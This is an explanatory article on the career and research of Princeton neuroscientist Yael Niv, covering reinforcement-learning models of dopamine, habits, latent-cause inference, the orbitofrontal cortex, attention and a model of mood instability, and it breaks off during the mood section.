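# Yael Niv's career in neuroscience, from Tel Aviv, Jerusalem and London to Princeton

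## Studies in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem and London, to 2007

Yael Niv is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton University who studies how people and animals learn from reward and punishment. She co-directs a joint Rutgers-Princeton centre that applies models of learning to mental illness, according to Women in Learning's *Our 2026 Distinguished Speaker*.

### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

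Most of her work builds on reinforcement learning, the process of learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. The term also refers to the family of algorithms that learn this way. The learner gets only a score, the reward, and must work out from it which actions were good, without being shown the right one.

To do so, the learner keeps a value for each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from that point on. It corrects the value whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error:

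δ = r + V(new) − V(old)

Here r is the reward just received, V(new) is the value of the learner's current situation, and V(old) is the value of the situation it just left. Many versions shrink V(new) a little, so that distant rewards count for less. The learner then multiplies δ by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to V(old).

For example, a monkey might see a light and, a moment later, get a drop of juice worth 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the light's value rises to 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the monkey cannot predict, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

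Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behave much like this. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, trace the discovery to recordings that Wolfram Schultz and others made from the midbrains of monkeys in the 1990s. The cells fired in bursts at unexpected rewards and at cues that predicted a reward, and they paused when an expected reward failed to come. Theorists, including Peter Dayan, who later supervised Niv, showed that a brain could use such a signal to predict rewards and to choose actions. These brief bursts and dips are called phasic dopamine. There was no comparable theory of tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level, until Niv proposed one in her doctoral work.

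### From programming to bumblebees

Niv worked as a programmer before she became a neuroscientist. She learned to program during her military service in Israel and decided never to do it again, according to WashU's *Growing Up In Science* (2022), the announcement of a talk on the less visible side of her career. She became a nature guide instead, but the pay was so low that she also took a part-time programming job. She meant to keep it for six months but stayed for seven years and eventually led a team of ten.

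Niv did not want to commit to a single discipline at university. Tel Aviv University turned her down once, then admitted her to an interdisciplinary programme that led directly to a master's degree. The programme let her study computational neuroscience, the mathematical modelling of the brain, when no bachelor's programme came close to the subject. She joined a computer science laboratory and took a second adviser in psychobiology. Her advisers were Eytan Ruppin, who worked in computer science and medicine, and Daphna Joel, a psychologist. Her degree was in psychobiology because, according to WashU, psychology had fewer compulsory courses.

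Niv's 2001 thesis was about bees. Animals that learn from reward must have some rule for changing the connections between their neurons, and earlier modellers had designed such rules by hand. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel, Ruppin and the mathematician Isaac Meilijson used simulated evolution to find one.

Each simulated bee flew over a patch of blue and yellow flowers and made 100 landings in its life. A small neural network steered it. The network's output cell combined the nectar just received with what the bee could see, and it resembled a neuron in real honeybees that responds to unexpected rewards. During the bee's life its connections changed according to

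ΔW = η(A·x·P + B·x + C·P + D)

where x is the activity of the input cell, P the activity of the output cell and η the learning rate. The numbers A to D and η were in the bee's genes. There were 28 genes in all: 15 described the network at birth and 13 described how it learned. The 100 bees of a generation foraged separately, those that gathered more nectar had a better chance of becoming parents, and the process ran for 500 generations. Offspring inherited genes but nothing that their parents had learned.

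Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. The other colour held 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest, so it was much worse on average. The better colour varied between generations, and the two swapped roles at a random point in the middle of each bee's life. Bees therefore had to learn which colour was better, because one born with a fixed preference would do badly.

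Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned. In all ten, nectar intake first jumped when the bees acquired a rule against landing on bare ground. Intake jumped again only in the successful runs, when eight genes reached the necessary values at almost the same time. The resulting networks had just four connections, and the ones that carried colour preferences changed only when nectar arrived.

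These bees also avoided risk, as live bumblebees do, although nobody had selected for this. The biologist Leslie Real had offered bumblebees blue flowers that always held 2 microlitres and yellow flowers that held 6 microlitres a third of the time and were otherwise empty. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but about 85% of visits were to blue. Economists usually explain such choices with a curved utility function, in which 6 microlitres are worth less than three times as much to the bee as 2 microlitres. An earlier neural network model of bee foraging had such a curve built in. Niv and colleagues left it out, and risk aversion still appeared, even in bees that had evolved in a world without risk. They backed the simulations with a mathematical proof and a test on a small robot.

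Suppose, as an extreme case, that a bee learns so fast that it remembers only its last visit to each colour. It always values blue at 2, and it values yellow at either 6 or 0. After one empty yellow flower it goes back to blue, and it can't correct its low estimate of yellow until it happens to explore. A very slow learner would average over many visits and value both colours at 2. Fast learning is useful in a changing meadow, and it also makes the bee avoid risk. Bees may still have a curved utility function, but Real's result no longer requires one.

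Most journals in the field reviewed and rejected the bee paper before *Adaptive Behavior* accepted it in 2002, according to WashU. That same year, Joel, Niv and Ruppin published a review of reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia, the deep brain structures that receive much of the brain's dopamine. Niv's web page, *Yael Niv*, lists the review and the bee paper as her earliest work.

### A doctorate across three cities

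Niv earned her doctorate from the Interdisciplinary Center for Neural Computation of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, but she spent her time in London, with Dayan at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London, and in Tel Aviv, with Joel. *Yael Niv, PhD*, her entry in the academic family tree Neurotree, lists both as her doctoral mentors. At Gatsby she also began to work with Nathaniel Daw, who co-wrote her papers on the speed of action and on competing controllers in the brain.

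She had planned to return to her software company after the doctorate and be promoted. She learned only at Gatsby that people doing a PhD think of staying on as academics. A 2004 entry in Dan David Prize's *Yael Niv* lists her project's subject as reinforcement learning and the basal ganglia. By the end, the project had narrowed to how motivation affects well-practised behaviour.

### How fast to work

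By 2005 reinforcement learning models could explain which of two levers a rat would press, but not how fast it would press, although many conditioning experiments measure speed. In these "free-operant" experiments, a rat in a box with a lever and a food tray sets its own pace. Hungry rats press faster than sated ones and, more surprisingly, sometimes work harder for water as well. Drugs that act on dopamine change an animal's pace at least partly at once, before it can have learned anything new.

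In *How fast to work* (2005), Niv, Daw and Dayan treated speed as something the animal chooses. The paper won an Outstanding Student Paper Award at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine learning conference. *Tonic dopamine*, with Joel as a fourth author, presented the theory at length and appeared online in 2006 and in print in 2007.

In the model the rat picks an action and a delay τ, the time it will take to complete that action. The worth of the pair is

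Q = expected reward − fixed cost − C/τ − Rτ + V(next)

The term C/τ is the cost of effort, which doubles if the rat does something in half the time. The term Rτ is the cost of being slow, or what the rat would on average have earned in the τ seconds it spends on one action. R is the average reward rate, the reward the rat earns per second in its present environment after subtracting its costs. V(next) is the value of the situation that follows.

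On a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of presses, waiting does not make the next press any more likely to pay. Only two terms then depend on τ, and the best delay is the one that makes C/τ + Rτ as small as possible. Its slope is −C/τ² + R. Setting that to zero gives

τ* = √(C/R)

If C is 4 and R is 1, the best delay is 2 seconds. If R rises to 4, it becomes √(4/4) = 1 second, so quadrupling the reward rate halves the delay. A rat that kept to its old pace would then lose 4/2 + 4×2 = 10 per action, against 4/1 + 4×1 = 8 at the new pace. *Tonic dopamine* loosely describes the delay in its main text as "inversely proportional" to the reward rate, which would cut the delay to a quarter, but its appendix gives the exact square-root relation.

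On interval schedules, a press brings food only after a certain time has passed, so waiting raises the chance that the next press will succeed, and the best delay is longer than on ratio schedules. This matches an old finding that animals respond more slowly on interval schedules, even when both schedules bring food equally often.

The formula also explains why hungry rats speed up even actions that don't earn food, such as grooming and pressing for water. C differs between actions, but R is the same for all of them. Hunger raises R by making each pellet worth more, so the rat should do everything faster to get back sooner to earning food. When Niv, Daw and Dayan made food 50% more valuable to their simulated rat, it groomed and sniffed less often, but did so faster.

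To pace itself like this, a brain needs a running measure of R. Niv and her co-authors proposed that tonic dopamine is that measure, probably in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia. This connects to the older theory because, when prediction errors are added up over time, each V(new) cancels against the next step's V(old), leaving essentially the total reward. Dopamine that slowly accumulates from phasic bursts could therefore track the average reward rate. Niv and her colleagues doubted this was the whole mechanism, since a rat that becomes hungry should speed up before it has collected any of its newly valuable rewards.

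Their main evidence came from John Salamone's laboratory. Rats with depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed almost normally when each pellet required one or a few presses, and far less than normal when it required many. Salamone concluded that dopamine helps animals overcome hard work. Cutting only R by 60% reproduced this pattern in the simulation, which suggests another explanation. By the square-root formula, such a cut lengthens delays by about 58% on every ratio schedule. But when each pellet requires few presses, the rat spends most of the session eating, so slower pressing barely reduces the total number of presses.

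The theory also separates the immediate effects of tonic dopamine from the effects of phasic dopamine through learning. In one of Salamone's tasks, a rat can climb a barrier for four pellets or walk freely to one. Healthy rats climb, but rats with depleted dopamine come to prefer the single pellet. Niv and colleagues predicted that a rat would still climb on the first trial after depletion, but slowly. Its preference would change later, as it learned from weakened phasic signals that the four pellets were worth less than before.

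Later tests in people have had mixed results. In *Dopamine Modulates Reward-Related Vigor*, Beierholm, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2013) gave 90 volunteers, in three groups of 30, either a placebo, 150 mg of levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine) or the antidepressant citalopram. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. On each of about 460 trials, the volunteers saw a possible prize of 1 to 100 pence and then had to pick the odd one out of three figures, usually within half a second. The prizes drifted up and down, and so did the average reward rate. People responded faster when recent rewards had been high, and this effect was stronger on levodopa than on placebo (t = −2.28, p < 0.05). The size of the current prize had no significant effect, which also fits the theory.

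The support is fairly weak. The effect of the reward rate was borderline on placebo alone (p about 0.06), and the levodopa and citalopram groups did not differ significantly. Levodopa also did not make people faster overall. They averaged 410 milliseconds, compared with 404 on placebo. If the drug simply raised the brain's estimate of R, one would expect faster responses overall. Dayan was also an author, so this was not an independent test.

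Zénon and colleagues tested the cost of time more directly in *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016). Healthy volunteers did two tasks that required physical force, once on levodopa and once on placebo, again double-blind. In the first task, more force meant finishing sooner, while in the second the duration was fixed and more force earned more money. If dopamine represents the cost of lost time, levodopa should increase force in the first task, but it did so only in the second. Likewise, in a model of the volunteers' choices, levodopa left the cost of time unchanged and altered how much effort a given reward was worth.

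*The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, a later levodopa study, gives some support to this second view. On the drug, its participants pressed harder for large rewards without noticing. None of these drug studies isolates tonic dopamine, because levodopa affects phasic signals too. The evidence on fast versus slow signals fits Niv's theory better. According to DePape's *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller*, Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues found that split-second changes in dopamine do not set the vigour of ongoing movements, and that levodopa helps movement by raising the baseline. Still, the claim that movement requires a dopamine baseline is weaker than the claim that this baseline measures the reward rate. The dopamine half of the theory remains in dispute, but the mathematics of the best pace does not depend on it.

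### Two controllers in one brain

An animal must decide what to do as well as how fast to do it, and the prediction-error theory also had a gap in explaining the choice of action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, called the theory an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action, since psychologists had long argued that at least two separate systems were involved.

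The classic evidence comes from rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever and then collect a pellet from a tray. Away from the lever, the rat then eats its fill of the pellets, or falls ill after eating them, so they lose their appeal. The experimenter then returns the lever but withholds the pellets, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. Rats press much less after moderate training, but after extensive training they press almost as much as before.

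Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explained the difference with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free control stores a single number for each action, the reward that has tended to follow it. This is quick, but the number doesn't record what the reward was, so the stored value of pressing stays the same even when the pellet has become disgusting. Model-based control works out the consequences of an action at the time of the decision. Pressing brings a pellet, and the pellet is now worthless, so there is no reason to press. This is flexible, but working through long chains of consequences takes effort and leaves room for error. Daw and his colleagues placed model-free control in the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, and model-based control mainly in the prefrontal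 cortex.

If the brain has both controllers, it needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. The paper proposes that each controller tracks how uncertain its own estimate is, and that the less uncertain one controls behavior.

Early in training this favours the model-based controller. Once the rat learns something about the pellet, a search through the consequences can immediately apply it to every action that leads to the pellet. Stored values change more slowly, because the information has to pass back one step at a time, from the tray to the lever. With long training the stored values become reliable, while each step of the search still adds a little computational noise. For a lever press, two steps away from the food, the model-free controller's estimates eventually become more certain than the model-based controller's, and the press turns into a habit.

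The same account also explains some less obvious results. Reaching into the tray is only one step from the food, so the search stays accurate. Rats remain sensitive to the food's value when reaching into the tray, even after long training, though the authors admitted that the evidence for this was weaker. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, they have less experience with each, so stored values stay uncertain. Lever pressing then remains flexible after training that would otherwise have made it a habit. If either brain system is damaged, the other controls behavior. Rats without normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum never form the habit, and rats with damage in certain prefrontal areas lose their flexibility even after moderate training.

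Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed that the search was noisy, though no one had measured this noise. Without it, there would be little reason for habits to take over in the model. Their simulations aimed to match the pattern of results rather than the exact response rates. They assumed a strict separation between the controllers to keep the argument clear, but said that the two probably interact, especially during learning.

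Together, the two theories predict that a change in motivation quickly affects how vigorously an animal acts out of habit, but only slowly affects what it does. Suppose a rat with a strong habit of pressing a lever for food becomes thirsty instead of hungry. Its stored values still favour the food lever, and it needs new experience before it switches to seeking water. Its pace, however, can change at once, because R has changed. Niv and colleagues argued that real habits follow this pattern.

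Niv's doctoral thesis, *The effects of motivation on habitual instrumental behavior*, was on this subject. She dates it to 2007, while Wikipedia gives 2008 for the degree. She was still writing the thesis when she moved to Princeton to join the laboratory of the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen.

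## The Princeton laboratory and its work on how brains represent a task

Niv joined Cohen's laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher in 2007 and soon thought she had made a mistake, because she loved Princeton and the university did not hire its own postdocs as faculty. A couple of months later a faculty position opened, and she applied, though she thought her chances were slim. According to WashU, she got the job on condition that she submit her thesis, which was still unfinished. Neurotree dates her faculty career from 2008. She holds a joint post in the Psychology Department and the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, and by 2022 she was a full professor.

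Niv's doctoral theories all started from a list of task states, the learner's internal descriptions of its current situation. Prediction errors correct the values attached to these states, but the modeller has to write the list. *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues, 2014) says most models assume that the animal "magically knows the true state representation of the task". The central question of her laboratory is where the states come from.

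A poor choice of states can keep an animal from learning well. If a rat treats every change in the light as a new state, it never meets the same state twice and can't reuse what it learned. It also goes wrong if it lumps together two situations that call for different actions, because it learns an average that is wrong for both. Gershman and Niv (2010) argued that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are very slow in realistic settings with many stimuli and actions, and that people and animals learn faster partly because they exploit the structure of the task.

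### Latent causes and the return of fear

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone and then gets a shock learns to fear the tone. An experimenter can make the fear fade by moving the rat to a different box and playing the tone without shocks, a procedure called extinction. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles found that the fear returned when they put rats back in the first box or in a third box that was new to them, though not in the box where extinction had taken place. If the rats had simply corrected the tone's value during extinction, the fear would not have returned.

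Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), explained this with latent-cause inference. Samuel Gershman was Niv's first doctoral student, and David Blei was a computer scientist at Princeton. In their model, the animal assumes that a single hidden cause produces everything it observes on a trial: the box, the tone, and the shock or its absence. It doesn't know how many causes there are. Before it considers what happened on the latest trial, it assigns these probabilities:

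P(old cause k) = N_k / (t + α)

P(new cause) = α / (t + α)

Here t is the number of trials so far, N_k is the number of those trials the animal has attributed to cause k, and α is the concentration parameter, which sets how readily the animal expects new causes. This prior gives more probability to causes that have been frequent, but always leaves some for a new one. The animal then multiplies each prior by the probability of the latest observation under that cause, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

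For example, after 20 pairings of tone and shock, with α = 1, the old cause has a prior of 20/21 and a new cause 1/21. Suppose the tone then sounds without a shock, which has a probability of 0.05 under the old cause and 0.5 under a new one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 20/21 × 0.05 = 1/21 for the old cause and 1/21 × 0.5 = 0.5/21 for a new one, so the probability of a new cause is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

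A change of box adds to the evidence for a new cause. If the unfamiliar box also has a probability of 0.05 under the old cause and 0.5 under a new one, the probability of a new cause rises to 5/6. The published simulations used a smaller α of 0.1, which would lower the earlier result to about 1/21 and this one to about 1/3. Inferring a new cause would then take a run of similar odd trials, rather than one.

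By the end of extinction, the simulated rat has attributed the shocks to one cause and the harmless tones to another. It keeps its old fear because the harmless tones changed only what it expects under the second cause. Back in the first box, the surroundings point to the first cause, and it expects a shock. In the third box, it divides its belief between the two causes, so it also shows some fear.

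An earlier model by David Redish and colleagues also let animals create new states, but mostly when expected rewards or shocks failed to come. It had trouble with experiments in which shocks came only in the second phase. Rats that first hear a tone on its own are slower to learn later that it predicts a shock, but this effect is much weaker if the shocks come in a different box. The rats then seem to treat the second phase as a new situation, even though no expected reward or shock has failed to come. The model of Gershman and colleagues reproduces this because any change in what the animal observes can count as evidence for a new cause.

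They also proposed that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, helps animals infer new causes. Setting α to 0 in the model removes this ability, and fear then no longer returns in the first box. Rats with some kinds of hippocampal damage behave this way, although two earlier studies with other kinds of damage found that fear returned as usual. Fear also fails to return in rats younger than about 22 days. More tellingly, it does return in rats that learned the fear when young but went through extinction after maturing, as it should if the ability to infer new causes is needed only when extinction begins.

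The 2010 model doesn't really represent time, so it can't explain why fear also returns after a wait of only 48 hours. To study time directly, Mirea, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *The Ubiquity of Time in Latent-cause Inference*, showed people pictures of microbes and asked which strain each belonged to. People were more likely to choose a strain they had inferred recently. In the best of three time-sensitive models, the current cause had a fixed chance of also producing the next observation, though people differed widely.

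Latent causes may also explain when an old memory will change. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the brain updates a memory when it attributes new events to the same cause, and forms a new memory when no known cause predicts them well. Making shocks gradually rarer, instead of stopping them abruptly, should therefore lead the brain to keep attributing events to the old cause and weaken the original fear memory. Gershman and Niv tested this in 2013 with the memory researcher Kenneth Norman and others, and reported that gradual extinction prevented the return of fear.

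### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of the task

Some task states look the same. Suppose a monkey finds food under the left of two plaques for a while, and then only under the right one. It can't see which phase it is in, so it has to remember what it last chose and whether that choice led to food. Wilson and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, combines such memories with sensory information to label the current task state, and that other regions use this label for learning. If so, an animal without a working orbitofrontal cortex should still learn, but only about states it can tell apart by its senses.

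Robert Wilson was one of the laboratory's first postdocs. Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Yuji Takahashi contributed the recordings from rats, and Schoenbaum shared senior authorship with Niv.

In a 1969 experiment with the two plaques, monkeys with orbitofrontal damage learned the first location as quickly as healthy ones, but they made more errors each time the food switched sides. Wilson and his colleagues simulated both groups with the same learning rule and learning rate. The simulated healthy monkeys had two states, "last found on the left" and "last found on the right", and could return to an old preference after a single surprise. The simulated damaged monkeys had one state, so they had to unlearn their preference at every switch.

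Another task required monkeys to alternate between two options. With a 5-second delay between trials, healthy monkeys reached about 90% correct, while monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. Without the delay, monkeys with the damage could learn to alternate. They could evidently still learn values but lacked a state that depended on memory.

Howard Eichenbaum's recordings in rats, first with Schoenbaum and later with Seth Ramus, suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks whatever the task requires. When an odour's identity predicted whether rats would get a reward, about 77% of orbitofrontal neurons responded selectively to particular odours. In the later study, which used the same apparatus, all that mattered was whether an odour matched the previous one. Only 15% of neurons were then selective for particular odours, while 63% signalled whether the odours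 matched.

The main rival theory holds that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes economic value, or how much an option is worth. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons that did this. Wilson and colleagues tested the two theories against dopamine recordings that Takahashi, Schoenbaum, Niv and others had published in 2011. Rats poked their noses into one of two wells for juice. One well delivered it quickly and the other slowly, and the delays swapped after a block of 60 trials. A healthy rat should be surprised by early juice at the formerly slow well, and the surprise should fade as it learns. Dopamine neurons in healthy rats did fire less by the end of the block.

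The swap changes nothing for a rat that can't keep the two wells apart in its map, since half of its waits are short both before and after. In rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on one side, the firing of dopamine neurons on that side didn't change over the block (p = 0.74). But when both wells improved on average, the firing declined with learning. If the damage had simply removed the values used to compute prediction errors, every reward should have stayed surprising.

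The damaged model at first failed to match one result. It predicted no change in firing at the final switch, between small and large rewards, but the neurons showed one. Wilson and colleagues put this down to an extra drop of juice that the experimenters sometimes gave to rats that were losing interest. Adding the drop to the model fixed the mismatch, but only an experiment without the drop could confirm the explanation. Most of the other evidence also came from experiments already known when Wilson and colleagues built the theory, but they did make new predictions, for example that after orbitofrontal damage an extinguished response should not return with time.

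*Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space* (Schuck, Cai and colleagues, 2016) used brain scans of 27 people to test the theory. Each picture showed a face and a house overlaid, and participants judged whether the face or the house was old or young. They kept judging the same category until the age changed, then switched to the other. They had to remember the current category, the previous category and the previous age. These three variables and the current age each had two possible values, which makes 2⁴ = 16 states.

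A computer classifier used activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to identify the correct state 12.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. It could recover all three remembered items, but not the age on view or information from two trials back, which no longer mattered. Participants with poorer decoding made more mistakes. Decoding accuracy also fell from 11% in the five trials before an error to 4.2% on the error trial.

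These results favour the idea of a map, but the signal is weak, and a correlation with errors can't show that the brain uses it to choose. The theory and the results also differ on where the map lies. Wilson and colleagues had expected their theory to apply mainly to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Schuck and colleagues found all three remembered items together only in the inner part, which other researchers associate with value, and they used a lenient statistical threshold for that search. The map and value theories may also be compatible, since a brain that works out values when it needs them must know which state it is in. The evidence against the value theory is strongest for the narrower claim that the region stores learned values and passes them to dopamine neurons.

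### Attention and what people learn about

A map of the task must also leave out irrelevant details. *Aging, Reinforcement Learning and Attention* gives the example of calling someone, for which you need to know where the dial button is but not its font or colour. In *Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms* (2015), Niv, Daniel and colleagues studied how people find the few features that matter.

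On each trial, volunteers in a brain scanner chose one of three figures, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. Only one of these dimensions mattered in each game, and one feature in that dimension, such as red, was the target. Choosing the figure with the target earned a reward 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others did so 25% of the time. The volunteers had to discover the target by trial and error, and it changed from game to game.

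Three colours, three shapes and three textures make 27 possible figures but only nine features, so learning about features is much faster. The study compared several ways of doing the task. One model learned a value for each whole figure, and another learned a value for each feature and added them up. A Bayesian model calculated how likely each feature was to be the target, given all the evidence so far. A fourth model tested one hypothesis at a time.

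The model that best matched people's choices corrected the values of the chosen figure's features after each choice and let the values of all other features decay towards zero. If a player keeps choosing red figures, red keeps its value, while the values of the accompanying shapes and textures fade because these change from trial to trial. The model ends up concentrating on one feature without calculating which is most likely. Activity in brain regions that control attention, including parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, tracked this narrowing.

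That study inferred attention from choices. Leong, Radulescu and colleagues measured it with eye tracking and brain scans in a similar task, reported in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (2017). Attention affected both how people valued the options and how much they learned from the outcome. Prediction errors in the striatum showed the same bias. Learned values also drew attention to the features that had led to reward. This loop speeds learning when attention settles on the right dimension, but it could make a person slow to notice that another dimension has begun to matter.

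Forgetting is probably not the full explanation. In a 2022 paper listed by Neurotree, Mingyu Song, Niv and others concluded that people combine value learning with hypothesis testing.

### Goals, subgoals and teaching

Another way to simplify a large task is to divide it into parts. Niv worked on this with Matthew Botvinick, then a neuroscientist at Princeton, who was interested in hierarchical reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, a learner groups actions into routines with their own subgoals. In one experiment, people steered a truck to pick up a package and then deliver it. Sometimes the package jumped farther away, but the total journey stayed the same length. Brain activity showed a prediction error for the subgoal of reaching the package, even though the final reward was no more distant.

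The laboratory's more recent work derives states from goals. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) note that a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. They define a goal as an order of preference over experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A state is a set of experiences that are equally good for the goal.

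For example, a rat might care only about how many more large drinks than small ones it gets. Three large drinks and one small one give a difference of 2, and so do two large drinks and no small ones. The two histories are the same state for this rat, but they could be different states if it also minded waiting.

In a 2024 paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Amir and his co-authors applied the idea to rats in an odour task much like the one in the dopamine study. They scored each rat's history by three differences: large minus small drinks, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. They then looked for the weights that made the rat's behaviour score highest. Real rats had larger weights on drink size and short delays than simulated rats that chose at random, but not on choosing either side. This shows that the method can recover sensible goals, but it is weak evidence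 that rats divide up their experience this way, because Amir and his co-authors chose the three possible goals in advance and compared the rats only with random behaviour. They also acknowledge that the theory takes the animal's basic observations and actions as given, so part of the original question remains unanswered.

Animals may not see a task as its designer does. In 2022 Song, Takahashi, Niv and others found that most trained rats did not learn the true structure of the odour task, contrary to what Wilson and colleagues had assumed. On some trials the odour signalled which well to visit, and on others it signalled that the rat was free to choose. The better well was the same on both kinds of trial. Even after long training, most rats made little use of what they had learned on the other trials when they were free to choose.

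Teaching raises a related problem, because a teacher may need to work out the learner's map of a task. In July 2026, Niv Lab (2026) announced that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted a paper on this by Niv's doctoral student Sevan Harootonian, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. In the study's task, a teacher sees the route a learner took through a network of points with rewards, and may reveal one link to help the learner plan a better route. A teacher who mentalizes, or reasons about what the learner knows, looks for the link missing from the learner's map. A teacher who uses a rule of thumb might just point to a large reward. Mentalizing can make teaching more effective but takes more effort. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the same task to language models and fitted their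 choices with the models used for people.

### Trainees and honours

Several people behind this work now run their own laboratories. Gershman received tenure at Harvard in 2021, and Wilson at the University of Arizona a month later. Angela Radulescu, who worked on attention, became an assistant professor at Mount Sinai in New York that year, and Angela Langdon left in 2022 to start a laboratory at the National Institute of Mental Health, according to Niv Lab's *Lab News*. Nicolas Schuck went to the Max Planck Institute in Berlin and Ming Bo Cai to the University of Tokyo. Stephanie Chan, another former doctoral student, went to Google DeepMind.

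Most of Niv's early honours were awards for promising researchers. She received a Sloan Research Fellowship, for early-career scientists, in 2010. In 2011 the Ellison Medical Foundation, which funded research on ageing, made her one of its scholars. She also won the 2012 Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honour for researchers starting independent careers, though the White House did not announce that year's winners until December 2013. SFARI's *Yael Niv, Ph.D* lists her 2015 Troland Research Award, which the National Academy of Sciences gives to young experimental psychologists. According to Niv Lab's *People*, she is proudest of an award for mentoring graduate students.

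## The turn to psychiatry and the Rutgers-Princeton center

In 2012 Niv heard the Swiss neuroscientist Klaas Stephan open a talk by telling his fellow modellers that psychiatry was in trouble and that it was their fault. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that Stephan worried that neuroscientists who studied memory, attention and decisions weren't talking to psychiatrists about the conditions they treat. Niv, who until then had done basic research with little thought for its uses, says she "really took it to heart". She shifted much of her research to psychiatry and took a year off to train towards a licence in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats mental illness by changing habits of thought and behaviour.

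### A clinic for testing models

In 2015 Niv and Steven Silverstein, a schizophrenia researcher at Rutgers, founded the Rutgers-Princeton Center for Computational Cognitive Neuropsychiatry (CCNP). Its testing site opened in Piscataway, New Jersey, in February 2017, with matching funds from the two universities. According to Princeton University's *New Rutgers-Princeton center uses computational models to understand psychiatric conditions*, modellers had mostly tested their theories on students and local volunteers. The new site was inside Rutgers University Behavioral Health Care, part of a mental health system that served over 12,500 people a year. Silverstein has since moved to the University of Rochester. Anna Konova, who studies decision-making in addiction, now co-directs the CCNP with Niv, according to the Rutgers Brain Health Institute.

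Researchers from both universities use the site to study how patients learn and make decisions. They fit mathematical models to patients' choices in simple tasks, then test whether the fitted parameters, such as learning rate, correlate with particular symptoms.

Niv objects to organising such research by diagnosis. Conditions such as depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder occur together more often than chance would explain and may share a cause, which suggests that there are too many categories. There also seem to be too few, because two people diagnosed with depression can have different symptoms and need different treatments. The Rutgers-Princeton Center for Computational Cognitive Neuro-Psychiatry adds that psychiatry defines illnesses by how they appear rather than by their biology, which may be one reason the development of new treatments has stalled. In 2017 Niv hoped that models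 would lead to diagnostic tools "more like a blood test" than a patient's own report of symptoms.

### How mood and reward can feed each other

Niv's best-known model of a psychiatric symptom is about unstable mood. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, started from the idea that good surprises improve mood and that a good mood makes rewards seem larger. Eran Eldar did his graduate work in Niv's laboratory. In their model,

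perceived reward = r × f^m

where r is the actual reward and m is mood, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The number f is the person's mood bias. If f is 1, mood makes no difference. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 feels like 10 × 1.2^0.5, or about 11, in a fairly good mood (m = 0.5), and like about 9.1 in an equally bad one.

The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning with a running tally of surprises:

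δ = perceived reward − v

v ← v + η_v·δ

h ← h + η_h·(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

Here v is the reward the person expects, δ is the prediction error and h is an average of recent prediction errors. The tanh function keeps mood between −1 and 1. The learning rates η_v and η_h set how fast expectations and mood change.

Suppose someone with a strong bias gets a reward of 10 over and over. The first few are pleasant surprises, so mood rises, the rewards feel larger than 10, and the person learns to expect more than 10. Once the surprises stop, mood returns to normal and the same reward feels like 10 again, which is now a disappointment. Mood falls further, the rewards feel smaller than 10, and expectations drop until an ordinary 10 is a pleasant surprise. In the simulation, where the reward stayed constant, expectations settled at 10 when f was 1, but expectations and mood kept swinging when f was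 1.2.

Eldar and Niv calculated that lasting swings appear when f exceeds e^((1 + η_v/η_h)/r), which is about 1.2 in their simulation. By this formula, the faster mood reacts compared with expectations, the less bias it takes to make a person unstable. Something unexpected also has to start the cycle, since a person who already expects exactly 10 is never surprised.

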